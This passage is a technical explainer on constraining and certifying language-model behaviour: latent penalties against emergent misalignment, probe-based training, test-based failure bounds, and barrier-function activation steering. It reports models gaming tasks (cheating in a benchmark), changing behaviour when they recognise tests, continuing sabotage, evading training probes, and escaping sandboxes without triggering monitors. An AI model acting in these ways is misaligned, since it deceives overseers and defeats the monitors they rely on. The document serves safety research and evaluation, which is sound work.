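In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu constrained a model's activations throughout training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Without the constraint, this raised the share of misaligned answers to 29 unrelated test prompts from 0% to 40%.

A sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers gave them about 131,000 latents. They selected 20 in three stages, using 44 prompts that they kept separate from the test:

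1. They compared the original model with the misaligned one and kept the 250 latents whose average value had risen most and the 250 whose value had fallen most.
2. They pushed the original model's activations in the direction each latent had moved, to see whether misalignment rose. They pushed the misaligned model the opposite way, to see whether it fell. They kept about 80 latents with the largest combined effect.
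3. They repeated both tests at many strengths and used the strongest push that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Among the latents that showed both effects, they chose the 20 that reduced misalignment most.

The training loss is

L = L_CE + λ · average of [Σ max(0, z − z0)² + Σ max(0, z0 − z)²].

Here z is a latent's value in the current model and z0 is its value in the original model on the same token. The first sum covers the latents that rose in the misaligned model, and the second those that fell. A latent adds nothing to its sum if it moves in the opposite direction from its change in the misaligned model.

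With λ = 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with almost no incoherence, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as without the penalty. With λ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. With the layers above layer 20 frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also reused the same 20 latents on other kinds of data, training on six target domains that included bad legal advice and insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow behavior became about 4% less frequent in relative terms. This suggests the different datasets produce misalignment partly through the same features.

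The selection procedure mattered. Penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Swapping some latents between the two sums also weakened the effect, so the penalty does more than keep activations small. Misalignment fell as Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized more latents, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalizing only the three latents added just before this drop had little effect.

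They also compared the method with a KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation prompting and steering the finished model. At similar levels of narrow behavior, penalizing the latents reduced general misalignment more than any of these did.

### Why the misalignment came back

All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model was still meeting the constraint, and a developer who watched only the penalty would have missed the returning misalignment.

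Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The latents may have changed their meaning as the model changed, so that holding them down no longer prevented misalignment.
- Training may have changed the first 20 layers so that they carry misalignment along other directions at layer 20, as h2 can replace h1 when only h1 is penalized.
- Training may have changed the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, so that they produce misalignment from activations that look safe.

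The paper reports that the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer-20 activations accurately after the longer training, which is evidence against the first explanation. This evidence is weak, because a latent's effect on behavior could change even if the reconstruction stays accurate. The paper also cites earlier findings that many latents keep their function when a base model goes through instruction training.

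To test the third explanation, they froze all the layers after layer 20 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so it doesn't require changes in those layers.

They then used activation patching. They ran the original model alongside the one in which misalignment had returned and, at each token of the answer, replaced the second model's layer-20 activation vector with the original's. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, although the second model's later layers were unchanged. Those layers therefore can't produce the misalignment without a signal already present at layer 20. In a second test, they patched only the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones, which they treat as weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

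Patching replaces the whole vector, so it shows where the signal is but not which direction carries it. To look for new directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their selection procedure on the model in which misalignment had returned. They scored each latent by how much misalignment it could add to the original model plus how much it could remove from the misaligned one. The new latents scored 14 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the original 20 latents. Layer 20 therefore still contained directions that affect misalignment, though their effects were weaker.

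Finally, they trained with 100 latents, combining those from the first misaligned model with those from the later one. Misalignment stayed lower at every penalty strength and throughout the longer training. This supports the second explanation, but the new set was also five times as large, and in their shorter experiments the number of latents mattered much more than which model they came from. Training with 100 latents from the first model alone would test whether the later model's latents mattered.

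Overall, the evidence favors directions at or before layer 20 that the latents don't cover. This is plausible because 20 latents cover at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions in this model's residual stream. The longer runs did not include a KL penalty, so they don't show whether an output-level regularizer would have lasted longer.

A behavior can also survive without moving to new directions. Nadaf edited a model's weights to stop them from writing along the persona directions. After the edit, bringing misalignment back took the same size of push on the activations as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the subspace that the edit had cleared. The edit had probably missed the weights that produce the behavior.

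Developers can avoid some of these problems by training for less time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that early stopping prevented emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Early stopping worked for insecure code but not for bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and was inseparable from learning the task. Developers also need to know when to stop, and with the 20 latents they would have had to test the model's answers to unrelated prompts to find out.

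### Training on a probe's judgments

If a developer trains a model on a probe, the probe may stop working as a monitor. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* using Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They asked the model to reply to toxic online comments and fitted linear probes at layer 20 to detect its toxic replies, using labels from a text classifier.

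They used the probes in two ways. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, the probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they used the text classifier to pick the replies instead. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. The gradient passes through the probe, so each update directly changes the activations the probe reads.

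Three kinds of probe were tested after training. The training probes supplied the training signal. The held-out probes were fitted before training but never used to train the model. The retrained probes were fitted to the finished model, to see whether any linear probe could still find toxicity. The table gives each kind's AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

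| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier selects | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe selects | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes select | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
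| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. DPO reduced this with either kind of selection, slightly more with the classifier. But probes worked much worse after training with the classifier, even though that training used no probe. So a constraint on outputs can make activations harder to read, as it did in the bird classifiers that matched a teacher's probabilities.

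Wehner and Fritz suggest that selecting replies with a probe rewards the model for keeping the features the probe detects, because these features separate preferred replies from rejected ones. They did not test this explanation, and it seems incomplete. The DPO loss contains only token probabilities, whichever tool selects the replies, so both versions are output-level training in our terms, and the probe only supplies the labels. Any difference between them must come from the pairs each tool selected.

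Adding the probe to the loss did little to reduce toxicity. In a separate comparison, even raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 brought toxicity no lower than 32%, compared with 40% without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but retrained probes were about as accurate as those retrained after ordinary fine-tuning. Toxicity therefore remained easy to detect, perhaps along slightly different directions.

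The ten probes also show that many directions can carry similar information. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe to a different set of 500 replies, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25. Some of this variation may be noise, since 500 replies is a small sample. But the variation also fits the explanation that 20 latents did not cover every direction that leads to misalignment.

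This experiment used one small model, with one run per setting. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a difference of three percentage points is three replies. Toxicity is also easy to recognize in text, whereas probes would be most useful for behavior that is hard to recognize, such as deception. In other experiments, models have learned to evade the probes used in their training. A developer should therefore keep some probes out of training and retrain others afterward, but neither step guarantees that the probes will detect everything.

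### Why a robust constraint may not last

Robust sets in control theory already allow for an opponent who chooses the worst disturbance within known bounds, so the theory could still apply to training that adapts to a constraint. But it would need a bound on what training can do in the directions the constraint leaves free, and developers don't have one.

Suppose e measures misalignment along one direction, starts at 0, and changes by at most 0.01 with each training step. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and after 1,000 steps e has typically moved by about 0.3. If the training objective favors a higher e, every step can increase it, and it can reach 10 in the same number of steps. A penalty that removed a tenth of e at each step would keep it at or below 0.1 however long training continued, but a penalty only limits misalignment along the directions it covers.

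Reward errors raise a similar problem. A trained reward model's error on any given answer is fixed, but the language model shifts during training toward answers that the reward model overrates. This happens because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* points out, developers first estimate the objective from data and then optimize it adaptively. If developers measured the error only on the reference model's answers, they have no bound on the error for the new ones.

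Engineers face this problem too when a controller optimizes a reward learned from people's preferences. *Goodhart in the Planner* studies planners that sample many courses of action and favor those with the highest learned reward. It derives a limit on how strongly the planner should favor them and a threshold for when it should not search at all. The planner can check the limit from its own sampling weights. This approach limits the optimization itself, so it doesn't require a list of every way the reward could be wrong.

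## What can each kind of constraint certify?

Developers have no bound on how further training will change a model, but they can stop training and try to certify properties of the current version. A certificate states a property, the cases in which it holds and the assumptions behind it. Output tests can support a certificate about how often the model fails. A program that corrects activations while the model runs can support a certificate about every step, but the certified property concerns the activations, so developers still have to show what it implies about the text.

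### Clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts from some source, and testers draw n prompts from that source independently. The model passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For n = 3,000 the limit is just under 0.1%. A model at that limit would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 tests raises it to 0.16%.

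The property here is an average failure rate, and the cases are prompts from the same source as the tests. The calculation also makes assumptions that are easy to break:

- The tests have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts also make 3,000 tests, but a model that always fails on 0.5% of prompts would pass all of them 22% of the time.
- The grader has to recognize failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
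- The developer has to choose the model before the test. If 20 versions each fail 0.1% of the time and the developer tests each one on 3,000 fresh prompts, at least one will pass with a probability of 64%.

A small KL divergence from a tested reference model also limits the failure rate, but only on prompts for which developers know the divergence.

### Prompts that differ from the tests

Suppose a model fails on every question about a certain drug, and such questions make up one in 10,000 test prompts. It has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If pharmacies then adopt it and 5% of their questions concern that drug, those questions are 500 times as common as in the tests, and the model fails 5% of the time. The certificate still gives a limit for smaller changes. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as common as in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so the certified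 limit rises from 0.1% to 1%.

The starting point of a task can matter as much as its subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models sabotage research, and none did so unprompted. But when a test began with a sabotage attempt already under way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Tests can also stop too early. The two-variable system that failed at step 7 would have passed any number of six-step tests.

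An average failure rate is a poor guide to the worst prompt, and attackers choose prompts because they cause failures. If the failure rate is 0.1%, even someone who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A deliberate search is usually much faster. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is an improvement, but a longer search time doesn't limit how often an attack succeeds. Testers could certify a limit for one fixed attack procedure by running it 3,000 times without success, but the limit would not cover a different procedure.

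### Models that recognize tests

The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model recognizes a share r of the n tests and always behaves well in those, only the other n(1 − r) tests provide any information, and the testers may not know which ones they are. With 3,000 tests and r = 0.96, only 120 tests are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

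A share that high is possible. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The test is one of those behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarizes Taylor and colleagues' report. Considering the possibility is weaker than recognizing a test, and recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. The 2.5% therefore shows how much a certificate could weaken, and is not an estimate for this model.

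Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its main figure from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the result. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rate for this effect.

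*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task with an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

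The bias can also make models look worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence also named what the benchmark measured.

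Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but a model may not need to write this down. AISI found that, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems of up to about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, so that they can detect unspoken recognition and steer activations during tests. If a model still passes after testers have suppressed its recognition of tests, the result is better evidence, but it depends on the testers having found the right direction in the model's activations.

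### How a barrier gives a guarantee while a model runs

In the car example, the barrier function was the distance to a wall. For a language model, developers can use a score b(x) that a classifier computes from an activation vector x, with b(x) ≥ 0 meaning safe. While the model runs, a program computes the score and changes any vector that breaks the rule, so that only vectors that satisfy it go on to the next step. This holds for an attacker's prompts as well as ordinary ones, a guarantee that random tests cannot offer.

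The guarantee, however, covers a narrower property. Cheng and colleagues guarantee that activations pass a linear probe. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses curved boundaries in a method called BarrierSteer, and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin. A barrier can also act on the text itself.

| Method | Guaranteed property | Cases covered | Main assumptions |
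|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Each layer's vector passes that layer's probe | Every step with the control running | None for the probe's verdict; for toxicity, an accurate linear probe |
| BarrierSteer | The vector stays in a learned region or moves toward it | Steps on which a local approximation holds | Smooth boundaries, small changes between tokens |
| Barrier Lyapunov filter | A toxicity score keeps a set distance from its limit | Suitable starting points in an idealized transformer | A smooth score, unlimited and continuous input |
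| Barrier on text | Every partial answer passes a text classifier | Every answer that the filter produces | At least one acceptable token at each step |

### Linear control and the meaning of "in probability"

Let p be the highest probability of toxicity that the developer accepts from Cheng and colleagues' probe, and let w be the direction in which the probe's verdict becomes safer. The verdict is acceptable when w·x is at least ln(1/p − 1). If it is not, the program adds the shortest vector that makes it so,

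θ = w · (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x)/‖w‖².

For example, let w = (1, 0), x = (0, 5) and p = 0.2. The probe starts at 50%, since w·x = 0. The program adds (1.39, 0), and the probe then gives exactly 20%.

Cheng and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction at each layer. They first posed the problem for all layers together, which would account for how a change at one layer affects later ones, but that problem has no closed-form solution. Solving each layer separately may use larger corrections than necessary, but every layer still passes its probe.

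The method is described as guaranteed "in probability", where the probability is the probe's own estimate that the text is toxic. The program meets the condition on the probe every time. However, the estimate equals the real frequency of toxic text only if the probe is well calibrated. Calibration is hard for corrected vectors because the program puts them all exactly on the boundary, whereas the probe learned from unmodified activations at the ends of human comments.

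To test the effect on the text, Cheng and colleagues had three models continue 300 prompts by up to 50 tokens each. Half of the prompts had toxic continuations in the original dataset. A separate classifier, trained on Twitter posts, judged the toxicity of the new text, and the researchers rated its quality without knowing which method had produced it. The control steered the models away from toxic text without a loss of quality. The theorem does not cover this result. Even if none of the 300 continuations had been toxic, the clean-test bound would have been 1%, and it would have applied only to prompts chosen in the same way.

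### BarrierSteer and large steps

Tran and colleagues replace the linear probe with neural networks, which can learn a curved boundary. They label each answer as safe or unsafe and give every token in it the same label. A harmless opening such as "Sure, first" therefore counts as unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful. This may help the classifier detect harmful answers early, but it also puts some ordinary activations on the unsafe side of the boundary.

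BarrierSteer follows one layer's vector from token to token. If the new vector x(t) has a negative score, the program looks for a change u from the previous vector x(t−1). It picks the u closest to the change that the model made, subject to

∇b(x(t))·u + α·b(x(t)) ≥ 0,

and continues from x(t−1) + u. Here α sets the strength of the correction. With a flat boundary and a safe previous vector, the corrected vector is always safe. With a curved boundary, the rule is only an approximation, because it uses the slope of b at x(t) and applies the correction at x(t−1).

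For example, let x be a single number and b = 1 − x², so that the safe region runs from −1 to 1. Suppose x jumps from −0.5 to 3. At 3, b is −8 and its slope is −6, so with α = 1 the rule requires −6u − 8 ≥ 0. The program sets u = −1.33 and adds it to the earlier value, −0.5. The result is −1.83, which is outside the region on the other side. A smaller jump, from −0.5 to 1.1, leads to −0.60, which is safe. Tran and colleagues assume that the vector's behavior is smooth and well approximated over a single step. Computing b again after each correction could show how often this holds between real tokens.

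When developers have several barriers, such as one for violence and one for privacy, BarrierSteer can merge them into

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …).

If the merged barrier B is zero or more, every separate score is too. B is slightly stricter than it needs to be. For example, with κ = 5 and two scores of 0.1, B is −0.04, so the program intervenes even though both conditions hold.

Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property. They evaluated the method on the text the models produced. Across four model families and ten kinds of attack, it substantially reduced the share of attacks that succeeded and preserved scores on general knowledge and school mathematics. It was 58 to 79 times faster than an earlier method that searches for a safe vector by gradient descent.

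### A safety margin in an idealized transformer

A barrier rule lets the score come as close to its limit as it likes, so a small error can push it over. Singh and colleagues use a barrier Lyapunov function to keep it further away. Let h be the toxicity limit minus the current score, and let ε be the smallest distance they will accept. One of their functions is

V = ln(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.69 at h = 0.2, 2.4 at h = 0.11, and rises to infinity as h approaches 0.1. The developer sets a target distance, say 0.2. Singh and colleagues prove that a system that starts at 0.3 never comes closer than 0.2, and that one that starts at 0.15 never comes closer than 0.15 and returns toward 0.2. The proof requires that the system not start out moving too fast toward the limit.

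Singh and colleagues give the strongest of the guarantees on activations, but for the least realistic system. They treat the layers of a transformer as continuous time. The program's input changes the first token's vector, while the score depends on the last token's vector. Attention carries the effect between them, which gives the score a relative degree of two. The input has no size limit and acts continuously. Developers also have to verify, for the weights they use, that the input can push the last token's vector in every direction throughout the operating region. At any given point this is true for almost all weights, but that doesn't establish it for a particular model at every point.

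Singh and colleagues do not model the separate layers, rounding, random token choice or attention restricted to earlier tokens found in real models, and they say their guarantees do not describe the behavior of a deployed model. They take the toxicity classifier as given and assume its score is smooth. In simulations of a small transformer, they measured the extra distance from the limit. They also calculated how large a disturbance the margin can absorb, but did not test that figure.

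### Barriers on the text itself

If the text so far is the state, the next token is the input. Tran and colleagues describe earlier work that takes its barrier from a text classifier and enforces it while the model chooses tokens. A rule of this kind for separate steps is

b(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(text so far),

with γ between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5 and the score is 0.8, the next score must be at least 0.4, the one after that at least 0.2, and so on. The score can never fall below zero.

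The proof needs no approximation, because a program can append each candidate token and compute the new score exactly. Rejecting a token also gives it a probability of exactly zero, which softmax alone never does. However, the filter may reach a point where every continuation breaks the rule. If ending the answer leaves the score unchanged, the program can always stop there, which is safe but may leave the user with an unfinished sentence. Tran and colleagues object mainly that this approach solves an optimization problem while the model writes and can slow it down considerably.

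As in BarrierSteer, the classifier is the part learned from data. It takes only text as input, so a model could satisfy it with an answer whose harm it doesn't detect, such as code with a hidden flaw. Liu and colleagues also treat text as the state, but their theorem and measurements concern whether an outsider can recover that state, and the theorem doesn't limit what a model writes.

### From the learned region to actual harm

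If the barrier works, any remaining harmful answers are ones the classifier accepts. Their rate can be very different from the classifier's error rate on its validation data.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts lead to toxic answers without control, and the probe detects 95 of them. The program moves the activations for all 95 into the safe region. In 80 cases the new answer is harmless, but in 15 the model expresses the same idea through directions that the probe doesn't read. Counting the 5 that the probe missed, 20 of the 100 answers are still toxic, even though the barrier kept the activations in the safe region every time and the probe missed only 5% of toxic cases on ordinary data.

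To bound that remaining rate, testers have to judge the controlled model's answers. This gives them the same certificate as clean tests, with the same 3/n bound and the same weaknesses. The barrier may still have greatly reduced the rate, and it may have made attacks harder, but its proof covers only the learned region, not harm.

### Leaving room for errors in an estimate

Engineers often have to limit a quantity they cannot measure. They estimate it with an observer, which runs a copy of the system's equations and corrects the estimate whenever the predicted output differs from the measured one. If the estimate is always within 0.2 of the true value and the true value must stay below 1, the controller can hold the estimate below 0.8. This margin reduces performance somewhat, because the controller may intervene when the true value is only 0.6.

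*Output Feedback Control of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Operational Constraints* (Menner, Hussain and Lavretsky, 2026), a paper from Boeing, uses the fact that an observer's error shrinks over time. Suppose the estimate approaches a limit of 1 as 1 − 0.5e^(−αt), and the true value is higher than the estimate by 0.3e^(−t), so the true value starts at 0.8. With α = 0.5, the true value is 0.81 at t = 1 and never reaches the limit. With α = 3, the estimate is still below 1 at t = 1 but the true value is 1.09, because the controller approaches the limit faster than the observer can correct its error.

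Menner and colleagues prove a general version. If at least one of the rates in the barrier rule is slower than the observer's slowest correction, the true state satisfies the limit after an initial period. If the first estimate is close enough, the true state satisfies the limit from the start. They simulated an aircraft whose angle of attack had to stay within 5 degrees, with no sensor for that angle. The controller kept the limit even though the estimate began 4 degrees off, but it could no longer guarantee this once they added gusts. They advise engineers to set the enforced limit well inside the aircraft's physical one.

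A developer can read a language model's activations exactly, so the estimate here is the probe's classification of what they mean. Singh and colleagues apply the same subtraction to classifiers. If a smooth substitute's score is always within 0.03 of the original classifier's, and the filter keeps the substitute's score at least 0.1 from the limit, the original's score stays at least 0.07 from it. This guarantee requires the 0.03 bound to hold everywhere. An observer's error can be bounded using the system's equations, but a probe's error is measured on a sample of labelled texts, and its error on other texts may be larger.

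Training against a probe can invalidate a bound on the probe's error that was correct before training. Suppose the probe's score was within 0.2 of the true level of harm on every text, and the developer then adds the score to the loss. Training can lower the score by changing the directions the probe reads while leaving the harm in other directions. The model might end with a score of 0.7 and a true level of 1.3. The score is below 0.8, as the old margin requires, but the error is now 0.6. The developer therefore has to measure the error again on the finished model, with fresh labels. Retrained probes help to find what the old one missed, but the developer has to measure their errors too.

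### Why a low training penalty certifies nothing

A run-time filter checks its condition on every new vector and acts on the result. A training penalty measures the condition on training examples and changes the weights, but nothing enforces the condition after training. In the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, misalignment returned to about 32% while the penalty was still close to zero.

A penalty of zero on every training example shows only that the model meets the constraint on those examples. They are not independent tests, because training fitted the model to them. In principle, a model could meet the constraint on all 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and violate it on every other prompt. The same applies to a KL penalty, a cost limit or any other term in the loss.

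Developers can certify either kind of constraint by testing it on new prompts. If no token's activations cross a chosen boundary in 3,000 independent held-out prompts, developers can be 95% confident that activations cross it on fewer than 0.1% of prompts from that source. This guarantee is no stronger than the equivalent one for outputs, and activations are less directly connected to harm. It could still be useful for behavior that graders can't recognize in text, provided that crossing the boundary indicates the same thing after training as before.

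Anyone who has the weights can switch off a filter, and its guarantee ends when they do. The effect of training stays in the weights until further training changes them, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Evidence after training

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. These methods address different assumptions of the clean-test bound. Simulated deployment can bring the test prompts closer to real ones and may give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Auditors search for prompts that random sampling would miss, although an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between tests and real use.

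A random sample of real conversations would best represent the cases that matter. If reviewers found no failures in 3,000 of them, the 0.1% limit would apply to the prompts that people actually sent during that period, with no difference between test and use for a model to detect. For a model with a run-time filter, reviewers could also count how often harmful answers had passed the filter, which the barrier's proof does not establish. But they would need to recognize failures that a model may have hidden, and the sample would provide little evidence about later attackers.

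Automatic monitors can cover far more conversations than human reviewers, but the absence of an alarm limits how much unsafe behavior could have occurred only if developers know how often the monitor misses it. AISI measured this for attempts to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.
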